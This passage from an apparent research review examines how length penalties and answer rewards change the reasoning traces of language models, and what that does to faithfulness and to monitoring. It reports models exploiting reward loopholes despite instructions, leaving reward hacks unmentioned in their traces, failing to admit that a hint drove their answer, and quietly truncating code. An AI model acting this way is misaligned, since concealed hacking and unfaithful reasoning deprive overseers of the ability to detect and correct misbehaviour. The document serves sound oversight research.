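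The survey describes two further precautions. One caps the reward for brevity to keep length from collapsing early in training, and the other adjusts the penalty's strength as the model's accuracy changes.

### What goes first

Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealised setting, their reward produces a model that always gives the shortest correct response. For a mathematics problem, that is usually just the answer, so the reward does nothing to preserve an explanation. A trace remains only because the model cannot yet reach the answer without it. This is Korbak and colleagues' working-memory argument.

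On 1 + 1, the model trained with an $\alpha$ of 0.4 identifies the two numbers, adds them and gives the sum, in three sentences. It leaves out the Peano axioms, which readers probably don't need. On harder problems, some of the lost text contributed more to the reasoning. According to Papernotes' *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, an online summary of the final version of the paper, verification fell from 4.6 to 1.2 instances per trace as the penalty increased, backtracking from 19.1 to 6.4 and exploration of alternatives from 26.3 to 2.1.

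The summary misstates some of the paper's accuracy figures, so its numbers call for some caution. Shorter traces would also contain fewer of all these behaviours even if the style had not changed. At an $\alpha$ of 0.4, the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs on MATH-500 shrank by 59%. If the counts come from that model, backtracking fell slightly more than length, by 67%, and exploration fell much more, by 92%. The trained model would then be trying far fewer approaches per thousand tokens.

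Two researchers who repeated and extended this work in 2026 found a likely cause. When they counted the word "wait" in correct answers during training, the longest correct answer to a given problem contained it more often per token than the shortest. A penalty that favours the shortest answer therefore also selects against "wait", even though the formula contains only lengths.

*ThinkPrune* includes an example of what a shorter trace can keep. The problem is to find the fewest miles that Suzanne can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. The original model used 453 tokens to understand the problem and 991 to check its first attempt, and it reached its 2,000-token limit with the wrong answer, 40. After training, the model used 166 tokens for understanding and 324 for checking. This left room for a full second attempt, in which it started the walks on a different day and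 reached the correct answer, 36.

At the reading speed assumed earlier, shortening from 4,086 tokens to 1,678 cuts reading time from about 12 minutes to about 5. But a reader looking for misbehaviour may want the parts that contributed nothing to the answer. An idea the model considered and dropped shows what it might do under slightly different conditions. Even text that no longer affects the answer can preserve signs of the considerations that shaped the model earlier in training, and a length penalty would probably remove it. Guan and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline.

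### The hint test

Counting steps cannot show whether a shortened trace leaves out what determined the answer. Researchers use the hint test for this, because it creates cases in which they know the cause:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D".
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches from another answer to the hinted one.
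4. They check whether the trace in each of these cases admits the influence of the hint.

The faithfulness score is the percentage of answer switches for which the trace mentions the hint's influence. Chua and Evans (2025) found a score of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic compares the test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student mentions it. In one of its examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer from D to C after the researchers put a hint in the question's metadata, but the trace did not mention the metadata.

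The test has some built-in error. Models sample their words at random, so a few answers would have switched to the hinted option without the hint, and in those cases a trace that doesn't mention the hint is accurate. A trained model may also follow the hint on different questions from the original model, so their scores can differ partly because they cover different cases.

The hint test also covers only one kind of omission, where the trace leaves out a cause it could mention in one sentence of perhaps a dozen tokens. A length penalty creates a much larger incentive to omit an argument that takes hundreds of tokens than to omit that sentence, and the test does not measure omissions of long arguments.

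### Two opposite results

The first version of Arora and Zanette's paper, from February 2025, and the May revision have no hint test, but the final version, for the NeurIPS conference later that year, includes one. According to Papernotes, the faithfulness score fell from 0.622 for the original model to about 0.5 for the shortened traces with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, which was still higher than the 0.301 for ordinary instruction-tuned models.

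The 2026 replication found the opposite. The two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B with the same formula on 2,400 mathematics problems of the same kind. They then tested these models, along with Arora and Zanette's own, on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with several kinds of hint. Faithfulness rose with penalty strength and the number of training steps. Across the trained models, the more a model's traces had shrunk on MATH-500, the more often they mentioned relying on hints, and the relationship was roughly linear.

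The replication differs from Arora and Zanette's work mainly in what it counts as an admission. According to the replication, Arora and Zanette searched the traces for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". The replication instead used a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, to judge the traces, and counted a trace as faithful only if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a trace includes the professor's preference for C and a stated intention to reason independently, but still ends at C. The keyword search counts this trace as faithful. The judge does not, because the trace presents the answer as independent of the hint even though the switch to C revealed the hint's influence.

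Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose that, out of 100 traces, the number that mention the hint falls from 60 to 50 after training, while the number of those that also admit relying on it rises from 30 to 40. The keyword score then falls from 60% to 50%, and the judge's score rises from 30% to 40%. A length penalty might have this effect if it removes passages where the model mentions the hint and then claims to ignore it, since they add tokens without changing the answer. Neither study has tested this explanation.

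The replication is good evidence that the definition matters. On Arora and Zanette's own models, the judge's score for every type of hint rose with the penalty. When the researchers used the looser definition, their scores matched the published ones within the margin of error for all but one model. So the disagreement does not depend on who trained the models.

However, the researchers got this match only after trying the hint at the start, middle and end of the prompt, which gave quite different scores. A match found by trying several set-ups is weaker evidence than one from a set-up fixed in advance. For their own experiments, they placed the hint in the middle of the question, which is more common in other studies and produced the most switches. Papers that put the hint in different places could therefore report different scores for reasons unrelated to training.

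Each definition suits a different purpose. The judge's question is closer to faithfulness, since it is about whether the trace gives the true reason for the answer. The keyword search is closer to what an overseer might need first, because even a trace that wrongly denies the hint's influence shows that the hint was there. An overseer who mainly wants to be alerted to outside influence could reasonably worry if mentions fall, even if the remaining ones are more faithful.

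The judge's labels may also be wrong, because a language model can mislabel reasoning, as one did in the study by Kou and colleagues. The replication's result would be more convincing if people had labelled a sample of the traces from before and after training.

### Comparing traces of equal length

If short traces are more faithful in any model, a length penalty could raise the faithfulness score just by making them more common. To test this on Qwen3-4B, the replication took the traces in which the model had switched to the hinted answer and grouped them by length. Among traces of similar length, those from the penalised models were still more faithful, and faithfulness varied with the strength of the penalty.

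The researchers then estimated how much of the gain the change in length could explain. They took the original model's faithfulness at each length and weighted it by how often the trained model wrote traces of that length:

$$F_{\text{expected}} = \sum_b w_b^{\text{trained}} \, f_b^{\text{original}}$$

Here $f_b$ is the share of traces in length group $b$ that are faithful, and $w_b$ is the share of all traces that fall in that group.

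For example, suppose the original model is faithful in 40% of its short traces and 20% of its long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, so its overall score is 30%. If the trained model writes 90% short traces, the shift in length alone would raise the score to 38%. If its actual score is 49.5%, length explains 8 points of the 19.5-point gain and leaves 11.5 points, or 59%, unexplained.

For the model with the strongest penalty, the replication also left about 59% of the gain unexplained. That model's traces therefore differed from the original's in more than length. The calculation does not establish that length caused the other 41%, because short and long traces may come from different kinds of question.

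Nobody has yet explained the remaining gain. The penalty applied only to correct answers to mathematics problems without hints, so it never directly rewarded the model for admitting that it had used one. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to faithfulness but found no reliable one. They also found that, among traces of similar length, those that used "wait" more often were more faithful. The penalty made the word rarer in mathematics, which makes the gain harder to explain. One of their guesses is that the model sometimes alternates between its own answer and the hinted one until it cites the hint to settle the matter.

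In a second test, after each switched answer, the researchers showed the model its own trace and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. To cancel out any general tendency to answer yes, they also asked whether the model could confirm that it had not relied on the hint. Where the trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to say it had relied on it. This was true even when it read traces written by the original model, so the difference was not only in the text. The penalty apparently changed what the model reports about a given trace, as well as the traces it writes.

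### Shortcuts

A model can also save tokens by doing less of the task. In the replication, Qwen3-4B had to count the mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one spelling mistake, "independant". The original model was right in 94% of 100 attempts. It usually recited the text word by word and checked each word. After 100 training steps with an $\alpha$ of 0.4, it was right in 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, it had judged the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes.

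A gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in fifty, and the test used only one text, so the evidence is only suggestive. The model chose the quicker method at the start of the trace, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as its wording. When instructed to work step by step, it returned to the word-by-word method, which suggests that training had changed its habits rather than its ability.

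An overseer who read one of these traces could see the problem, because the trace shows the model skipping whole paragraphs. A second experiment produced a shortcut that did not appear in the trace. In each task, the model had to move one function out of a class, a block of code that contains several functions, and return the complete code. A more heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class. On two of the tasks, it often stopped just before where the old function had been and left out everything after it.

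None of the missing functions needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function did need editing, the model's performance recovered fully. They conclude that the model skipped only the copying and essentially completed the task. A user might disagree, since replacing the original file with this output would delete working code. A language model that read the traces could not tell that the code would be incomplete.

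The missing code is a case of direct reward because the formula counts tokens in the whole output, including the answer. *ThinkPrune* also applies its limit to the trace and the answer together. A developer who wants shorter reasoning but complete answers could count only the tokens between the reasoning tags. This is another use for a reliable boundary between the two. But the model could then move its reasoning into the answer, so the developer would have to check for that.

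The penalty had smaller effects on other answers. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three penalised models refused curtly more often and refused with an explanation less often, while the total number of refusals changed little. In 100 ordinary conversations, a language model compared the answers with those of an unpenalised version and found no clear difference in confusion, invented facts or tone.

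### Larger models and heavier compression

The models in these hint tests had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and about 100 steps of training on mathematics had shortened their traces. A frontier developer may apply a length penalty for much longer, on programming and other multi-step tasks, using an unpublished formula. Hou and colleagues shortened the traces of a 32-billion-parameter model, but measured accuracy and length rather than faithfulness. Running the hint test on that model before and after training would be a first step that needs little compute.

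Under a length penalty, a larger model's trace could be more or less informative than a smaller model's. A more capable model may describe its reasons better in a few words. But it may also need fewer words to reach an answer, and recent models can already do some arithmetic with only filler between the question and the answer. The accuracy reward would then preserve less of the trace, and a length penalty could remove more of it without a drop in test scores that the developer would notice.

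Heavier compression must eventually reverse the gain in faithfulness, since an empty trace contains no admissions. The replication's most compressed model wrote about 15% as much as the original, and the researchers could not shorten its outputs further without making it less capable. In every version of Qwen3-4B they tested, faithfulness was highest at about the same intermediate length and lower for the shortest traces. So far, the penalty has moved traces towards that length, but a stronger penalty could make them shorter than that.

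## How rewards on the answer change the trace

Rewarding only the final answer for its length or wording might also change how the model reasons after a few hundred training steps. This spillover is harder to foresee than the effects of length penalties and language-consistency rewards, which depend on the text of the trace. Two features of ordinary training cause it.

### Through the text and through the weights

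A language model writes a trace $c$ after reading the question $q$, and then writes the answer $a$ after reading both. Leaving aside clipping, reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[A\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid q) \;+\; A\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid q, c)\Big]$$

Here $A$ is the output's advantage and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. The first term makes the trace more or less likely, and the second does the same for the answer. The same advantage multiplies both terms, even if the reward depends only on the answer.

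Suppose a rule rewards answers of fewer than 100 words, and the model writes 16 outputs for one question. In eight traces the model plans to cover two points, and in the other eight it plans to cover ten. Six of the two-point traces lead to a short enough answer, but only two of the ten-point traces do. Half the outputs pass, so GRPO gives each passing output an advantage of +1 and each failing output −1. The two-point traces average +0.5 and the ten-point traces average −0.5. Training therefore makes short plans more common, even though the rule doesn't count the words in the trace.

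*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional spillover, because the answer is conditional on the trace before it. If both kinds of plan led to short answers equally often, both averages would be zero and the effect would disappear.

Their second mechanism, parametric spillover, does not require such a link. Because the same weights produce the trace and the answer, training a model to write terse answers may also make its traces terser.

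Conditional spillover should be strongest where the trace most influences the answer. However, the accuracy reward also protects the steps that the model needs to solve the problem.

### Three experiments

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), found that training a model against a monitor that checks its traces can leave it misbehaving in ways the monitor no longer detects. They proposed that developers train only against monitors that are given the output but not the trace. Drori and colleagues tested whether this is enough to keep traces informative.

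The training reward combined the usual reward for completing the task with a penalty on the answer. The check used for the penalty was also applied to the trace, but that result was never used in training. All results are averages over ten runs.

| Model and task | What the rule penalised in the answer | Change in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B solves a puzzle and submits the solution to a checking script | The word "verifier" or, in other runs, any account of reading the script | The model mentioned reading the script less often |
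| A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model factors the derivative of a polynomial | The derivative in fully expanded form | The expanded form disappeared |
| Qwen3-4B answers a question that comes with a hint | Any mention of the hint | The model mentioned the hint much less often |

In the first and third tasks, the researchers chose the correct answer at random, so the model could find it reliably only in the script or the hint. The model kept answering correctly, so some traces left out what had determined the answer. In an earlier experiment by the same group, penalizing the word "detector" in the answer could reduce its frequency in the trace to zero.

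The polynomial task does not show this kind of omission, because the unwanted behaviour is writing the expanded derivative itself, so leaving it out of the trace conceals nothing. The researchers accept this and treat the result as evidence that a rule on the answer can change the kind of reasoning a model does. This may be the more relevant finding for legibility, because an exact-match rule about one algebraic expression changed how the model worked through the problem.

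In all three tasks, the traces lost only text that the model did not need. This is compatible with Korbak and colleagues' argument that a trace keeps what the model needs as working memory. The experiments used fairly small models and penalties chosen to provoke spillover, so they cannot show how often it occurs in ordinary training.

### Separating the trace from the reward

Drori and colleagues propose one remedy for each mechanism. For parametric spillover, they use two models, one to write the trace and one to write the answer, so updates to the answer model cannot change the weights that produce the trace. They call this "mind and face", and it builds on a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo.

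For conditional spillover, they remove the answer rule from the part of the update that concerns the trace:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[A_{\text{task}}\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid q) \;+\; \big(A_{\text{task}} + A_{\text{rule}}\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid q, c)\Big]$$

$A_{\text{task}}$ is the part of the advantage from completing the task, and $A_{\text{rule}}$ is the part from the rule on the answer. With this method, called reward targeting, the short plans in the earlier example would get no credit for the short answers that followed them.

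In the puzzle task, using both remedies together eliminated the spillover and kept the training reward high. In the polynomial task, most of the expanded derivatives returned to the trace without lowering the reward. In the hint task, the model again mentioned the hint about as often as it did without a penalty, but its training reward fell almost to zero. Either remedy alone also reduced the reward there. The paper's abstract calls the remedies a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain in monitorability or performance without a loss in the other, which fits the first two tasks better than the third.

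Both remedies require a clear boundary between the trace and the answer. Reward targeting also requires separate scores for the task and the rule, so it does not work with a grader that gives one combined mark for correctness and style.

DeepSeek took a more limited precaution with R1 by giving the helpfulness reward model only the final summary. In the version of GRPO that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the trace shares the summary's advantage, so training still reinforced traces that tended to precede high-scoring summaries, even though the reward model never saw those traces.

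### Whether plain format rules spill over

Searching for the word "verifier" is as mechanical as searching for a closing tag and takes as little compute. But unlike a closing tag, "verifier" refers to something an overseer would want to know about. The experiments on spillover therefore show that a very simple rule can cause it, but not that a rule purely about form can.

A tag rule can cause conditional spillover only while the model still breaks the format, and it may then simply favour short traces.

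A format rule can change the trace. When Shao and colleagues rewarded solutions for having a non-empty box, Python became more common in them.

Yan and Hewitt's word-count task is a closer test because the program counted only the words in the answer. The models learned to exceed a word limit while reasoning in their traces about how to stay within it. For comparison, Yan and Hewitt trained a copy of each of their three models with a reward for staying within the limit. After 120 steps, these copies never exceeded the limit and the others always did.

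Even so, training had probably changed the traces of the models that exceeded the limit. When Yan and Hewitt had the original, untrained model write answers from these traces, it often exceeded the limit too, apparently because the traces listed many topics to cover. Conditional spillover would produce such traces, since a long list of topics tends to lead to a long answer. The statements about the limit may have survived because they had little effect on the answer's length.

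The stronger of two monitors caught more violations than the weaker one, partly because it recognised that a long list of topics could lead to an answer over the limit. It still missed most of them. Across this task and two others, judging responses and writing code, it flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward.

Yan and Hewitt also removed the limit from the prompt, in case the conflict between prompt and reward had caused the problem. They scored monitorability from 0 to 1, where a high score requires the monitor to catch violations without raising many false alarms.

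| Model | Limit in the prompt | No limit in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Nemotron | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The scores stayed low, so an open contradiction is not necessary. The largest model did better without the limit because its traces listed more topics, but its score with the limit varied so much between runs that the improvement is uncertain.

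A different experiment combined a tag reward with a reward for passing tests. Researchers trained Olmo-3-32B on programming problems that it could almost never solve, in environments with known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but it learned to use them. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for diverging from a reference copy of itself. The traces in those runs were consistently less faithful, meaning that the model used a loophole its trace did not mention.

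The tag reward was the same with and without the KL penalty, so it cannot explain the difference in the rate of unfaithful traces. The penalty probably caused the difference by keeping the trace close to what the reference model would have written, since that model would seldom have described using a loophole. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the answer, the rate of unfaithful traces fell by about half but stayed above the rate without a penalty. The remaining effect may be parametric spillover.

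The results varied by model. Qwen-2.5-32B often failed to mention the loopholes even without the penalty, and almost never mentioned them with it. The strength of the penalty may matter too. The researchers used a coefficient of 0.02, while *DeepSeek-R1* gives 0.001 for R1-Zero.

There is evidence that rules about boxed answers and word counts can change a trace, but no comparable evidence for rules about tags. None of these experiments had people judge whether the traces became harder to follow.

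### Putting the reward into words

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy for traces that don't reflect what the reward favours. It requires training the model twice:

1. During the first run, they store sample outputs and their rewards every ten steps.
2. A language model reads outputs with widely differing rewards and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. They add each description to an untrained model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward most.
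4. They train the model again from the start. The description appears in the prompt for half of the outputs, but the update treats every output as a response to the ordinary prompt.

In the word-count task, one description read "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit." After the second run, models tended to mention the real aim in their traces even though the prompt did not include the description. Across the three tasks, the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%.

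The method doesn't require the developer to know about the flaw in advance, but the second run roughly doubles the cost of training, and on one task the monitor began to flag models whose reward had no flaw. In the word-count task, the method raised gpt-oss-20b's monitorability score from 0.31 to 0.91, but gpt-oss-120b's score fell slightly, partly because that model now exceeded the limit only 45% of the time. A developer who can read an accurate description of a faulty reward would usually do better to fix the reward.

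### Graders that judge the trace

A format rule gives the same reward to a trace that admits cheating and to an equally well-formatted one that doesn't, whereas a grader that judges content can score them differently. If the grader penalises signs of misbehaviour in the trace, the model can raise its reward either by behaving better or by mentioning its misbehaviour less.

R1's safety reward model graded the reasoning as well as the summary. DeepSeek trained it to catch harmful content in either part, using responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. This is a reasonable aim if users can read the trace, but it also puts direct pressure on the trace's content. For example, a trace that considers a dangerous request in detail before refusing it might score lower than one that refuses immediately.

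A grader can also reward disclosure. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models on prompts containing something intended to influence the answer. One call to a language model checks whether the answer matches the intended outcome, without seeing the trace. A second call checks whether the trace gives the influence as a reason and commits to that outcome, without seeing the answer. The reward depends on both:

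| | Trace admits the influence | Trace does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the intended outcome | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not match | −2 | 0 |

When a model's answer follows the influence, admitting the influence raises the reward by six points. A penalty for admitting an influence the answer doesn't follow discourages false admissions. But a model that follows the influence and admits it gets 4, while a model that ignores the influence and doesn't mention it gets 0. The reward could make a model easier to influence as well as more open about it.

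The researchers who trained Olmo-3-32B also tried penalising unfaithful traces. A penalty of 0.5, compared with a reward of 4 for successfully using a loophole, was enough to make the traces faithful. However, they measured faithfulness with the same language model that gave the penalty, so part of the improvement may come from satisfying that judge. The models with faithful traces also behaved worse on separate tests of misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons openly about cheating may absorb the bad behaviour more deeply.

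### What Google measured

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), contains one of the few measurements from a frontier developer of what happens when graders can see the trace. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in relative terms. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

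If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the model's admissions would therefore have recorded a small decline in hacking while the total was rising.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the graders could no longer see the trace. The model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning. This supports Google's conclusion that the graders' access to the trace caused the decline. It is also some evidence that grading answers alone does not always cause spillover, at least in a run of that size. But the two runs may have differed in other ways.

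### OpenAI's accidental grading

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders could see the traces during part of the training of several released models. It found the error by building a system to detect such access and applying it to past runs. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic also reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function for three Claude models.

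OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) examines the evidence for this conclusion. Redwood had seen an early draft of the disclosure and suggested changes.

OpenAI compared graders that could see the trace with graders that could not. Their scores agreed about as often as those of two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. The models' monitorability scores, measured with the method of Guan and colleagues, also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

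OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the trace. Training this way, in varying amounts, did not change the properties of the trace that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. In all but one of the experiments, graders saw the trace in more samples than they had by accident in the training of any released model.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. Its main doubt is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, two graders that don't see the trace might disagree on 3% of outputs because their prompts differ, which would mask a 1% change caused by seeing the trace.

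In a very large training run, access to the trace could matter even if it changed only 1% of a grader's scores. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the outputs in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, as Redwood supposes it might have, changing 1% of that grader's scores would have affected about 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks that even this fraction of the run could involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how training damages monitorability.

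Redwood also describes how an important effect could leave the monitorability score unchanged. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected traces, and the grader marked down only those traces. The model might stop mentioning it and otherwise reason as before. A monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, but researchers would lose evidence about the model's aims. Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

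Google found a large effect and OpenAI found no measurable one, but the two results are compatible. Google measured whether the model mentioned its reward hacks, which is close to the kind of property that concerns Redwood. OpenAI's experiments measured other properties, and the affected grader scored only a small share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs. The effect probably also depends on what the grader judges. An admission in the trace is much more likely to lower the score from a grader that looks for cheating than from one that checks factual accuracy.

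Redwood warns against focusing too much on keeping graders from seeing traces. It thinks spillover from rewards on the answer very plausibly affected these models more than the small amount of accidental grading did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models, which can pass on faults in their reasoning traces, may also have had a larger effect than the accidental grading.

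## What the side effects mean for monitoring

A monitor can fail because the trace lacks the information it needs, or because the trace holds that information in a form it cannot use. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* describes the first problem with conditional mutual information, $I(Z;O \mid X)$, which measures how much the trace $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$ once the prompt $X$ is known. If it is zero, even an ideal monitor can learn nothing about the output from the trace. A real monitor may still miss information that an ideal one would find when the quantity is positive.

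Mixed languages and padding mostly make the information in a reasoning trace harder to use, so translation, summaries and stronger monitors can help. Compression and template-following can remove the information altogether, in which case even a strong monitor can at best infer what is missing.

### Scoring monitorability

To test a monitor, researchers need cases in which they already know what it should find. Guan and colleagues obtain them in three ways:

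- Intervention tests change the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. The hint test is one example. Another adds a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Human experts listed three ways to solve it, all from relativity. If the model gets the right speed, the monitor should find one of them in the trace.
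- Outcome-property tests use outputs with a feature that researchers can check independently. If a model passes every test on an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of that.

The full suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The score is called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

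The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 outputs that cheat and wrongly flags 20 of 200 that do not, its score is TPR × TNR = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags outputs at random half the time scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

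A more common score, F1, combines the share of real cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so it changes with how common misbehaviour is. Suppose a monitor is right about 99% of cheating outputs and 99% of honest ones. Its F1 is 0.99 if half the outputs cheat, but only about 0.66 if one in a hundred does. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. This matters when comparing rewards, because a reward can change how often a model cheats as well as how openly it reasons.

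For intervention tests, Guan and colleagues adjust the true positive rate to allow for coincidence. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, so the monitor gets the full detection score if it flags 71% of the hinted answers. In process tests, a model may use the right theorem but get the wrong answer because of an arithmetic slip. This leaves no clear negatives, so the score is just the true positive rate.

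Monitors that read only the trace did much better than those that read only the model's actions and answers, and monitors that read everything generally did best. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor. During OpenAI's large training runs for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, average monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a dip in the middle of the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. Average monitorability tended to rise and fall with trace length.

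Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully reduced monitorability at that scale, though they stress that two runs are little evidence. They also warn that a length penalty should, in principle, teach a model to suppress anything it does not need for its final answer. The average across their test suite might not reveal such a narrow loss of monitorability, since training a model not to mention three topics related to the tests lowered monitorability on only one of the 13 evaluations.

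### What each side effect costs a reader

The table shows how far each remedy could help.

| Side effect | Translation | Summary | Stronger monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages | Restores most of the meaning | Helps if the summariser knows the languages | Helps if it knows more languages |
| Padding | No help | Saves time but may drop a vital line | Copes better with long text |
| Compression | No help | No help | Can infer some missing steps |
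| Template-following | No help | May make the trace more convincing | May notice that the answer does not follow |

A person who reads only English cannot understand passages in another language, while a model that knows both languages can understand nearly all of them. Translation lets the person understand most of what they would otherwise miss. However, a translator has to choose one reading of an ambiguous phrase, and the translation may not show that other readings were possible, so a reviewer who finds something suspicious should check the original.

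There is no dictionary for o3's odd vocabulary, but it may not hinder a model monitor much. Guan and colleagues reason that if such wording hid relevant information, monitorability scores would fall. For traces of similar length, o3 scored about as well as o4-mini, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes fairly ordinary English, scored lowest of the models tested. The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, was also an OpenAI model, so it may have been unusually good at reading o3, and human readers could miss much more of the relevant information.

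Padded traces take people longer to read, and padding can also harm model monitors. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) cites evidence that verbose traces make weak models worse at oversight. This is consistent with the finding that longer traces are easier to monitor, because a model that reasons for longer usually does more work in the text. Extra length alone helps a monitor very little. In the coding experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, one model received a reward for length and another for informative traces. Both models' traces averaged about 235 tokens, but the monitor caught 3.9% of the first model's cheating and 37.4% of the second's.

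A program can delete exact repeats without losing anything. A written summary is riskier, because the summariser decides what matters and may leave out a passing remark about a hint. Outsiders often cannot check what a summary omits. Guan and colleagues could not include Gemini 2.5 or the Claude 4 models in their comparison because the companies released only summaries of those models' reasoning.

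A person reading a compressed trace has to reconstruct the missing steps. To measure the resulting loss, *Monitorability Is Trainable* trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. A language model graded the traces for coverage and legibility on Emmons and colleagues' scale, and the score was the geometric mean of the two grades. A trace with full coverage but a legibility of 1 would therefore score 2 out of 4.

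| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (subject knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

These losses are modest, at most 8%, but they were still growing when training stopped.

An overseer can try to recover missing reasoning by asking the model follow-up questions. OpenAI kept the model's trace and answer in context and asked questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitorability improved when the monitor also read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. Reading only the reply helped less. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

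A developer can also avoid short traces by running a smaller model for longer. In OpenAI's tests, this could match the ability of a larger model run at low reasoning effort and make the traces easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a monitorability tax.

Template-following is harder to deal with because the trace looks complete. A person or a model monitor may stop looking after finding a plan, a derivation and a check. A stronger monitor can test whether the answer follows from the steps, but that will not help if the steps are sound and the model reached the same answer in some other way. Only tests that alter the trace can reveal this.

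Some misbehaviour also needs no reasoning. When Guan and colleagues gave models tasks in which the tools always failed, a model could claim that it had finished, and some traces gave no sign that the claim was false. Letting the monitor read the final answer usually helps, but the answer can also mislead it. In a few of OpenAI's training runs, text in the answer that was apparently meant to fool a reward model fooled the monitor instead.

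### Weak monitors and strong models

A developer may not want its strongest model to act as the monitor, because that model costs more to run and may share the faults of the model it is watching. It is therefore important to know whether weaker models can follow a stronger one's trace. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with 84,396 traces from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam:

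1. They selected problems that all 12 models had solved.
2. They cut each trace at many points, from near the start to the end.
3. They gave each partial trace to a small model, which continued the reasoning and answered. The small models had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters.
4. They averaged the small models' accuracy over all the cutting points.

A model has high average transfer utility if its written steps help a weaker model early on. A second measure shows whether the help arrives steadily or in a few bursts, so that a model cannot look good merely by putting the answer first.

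The table lists six of the models. A brevity rank of 1 means the shortest traces, and a transfer rank of 1 means the most help to weaker models.

| Model | Accuracy | Brevity rank | Transfer rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

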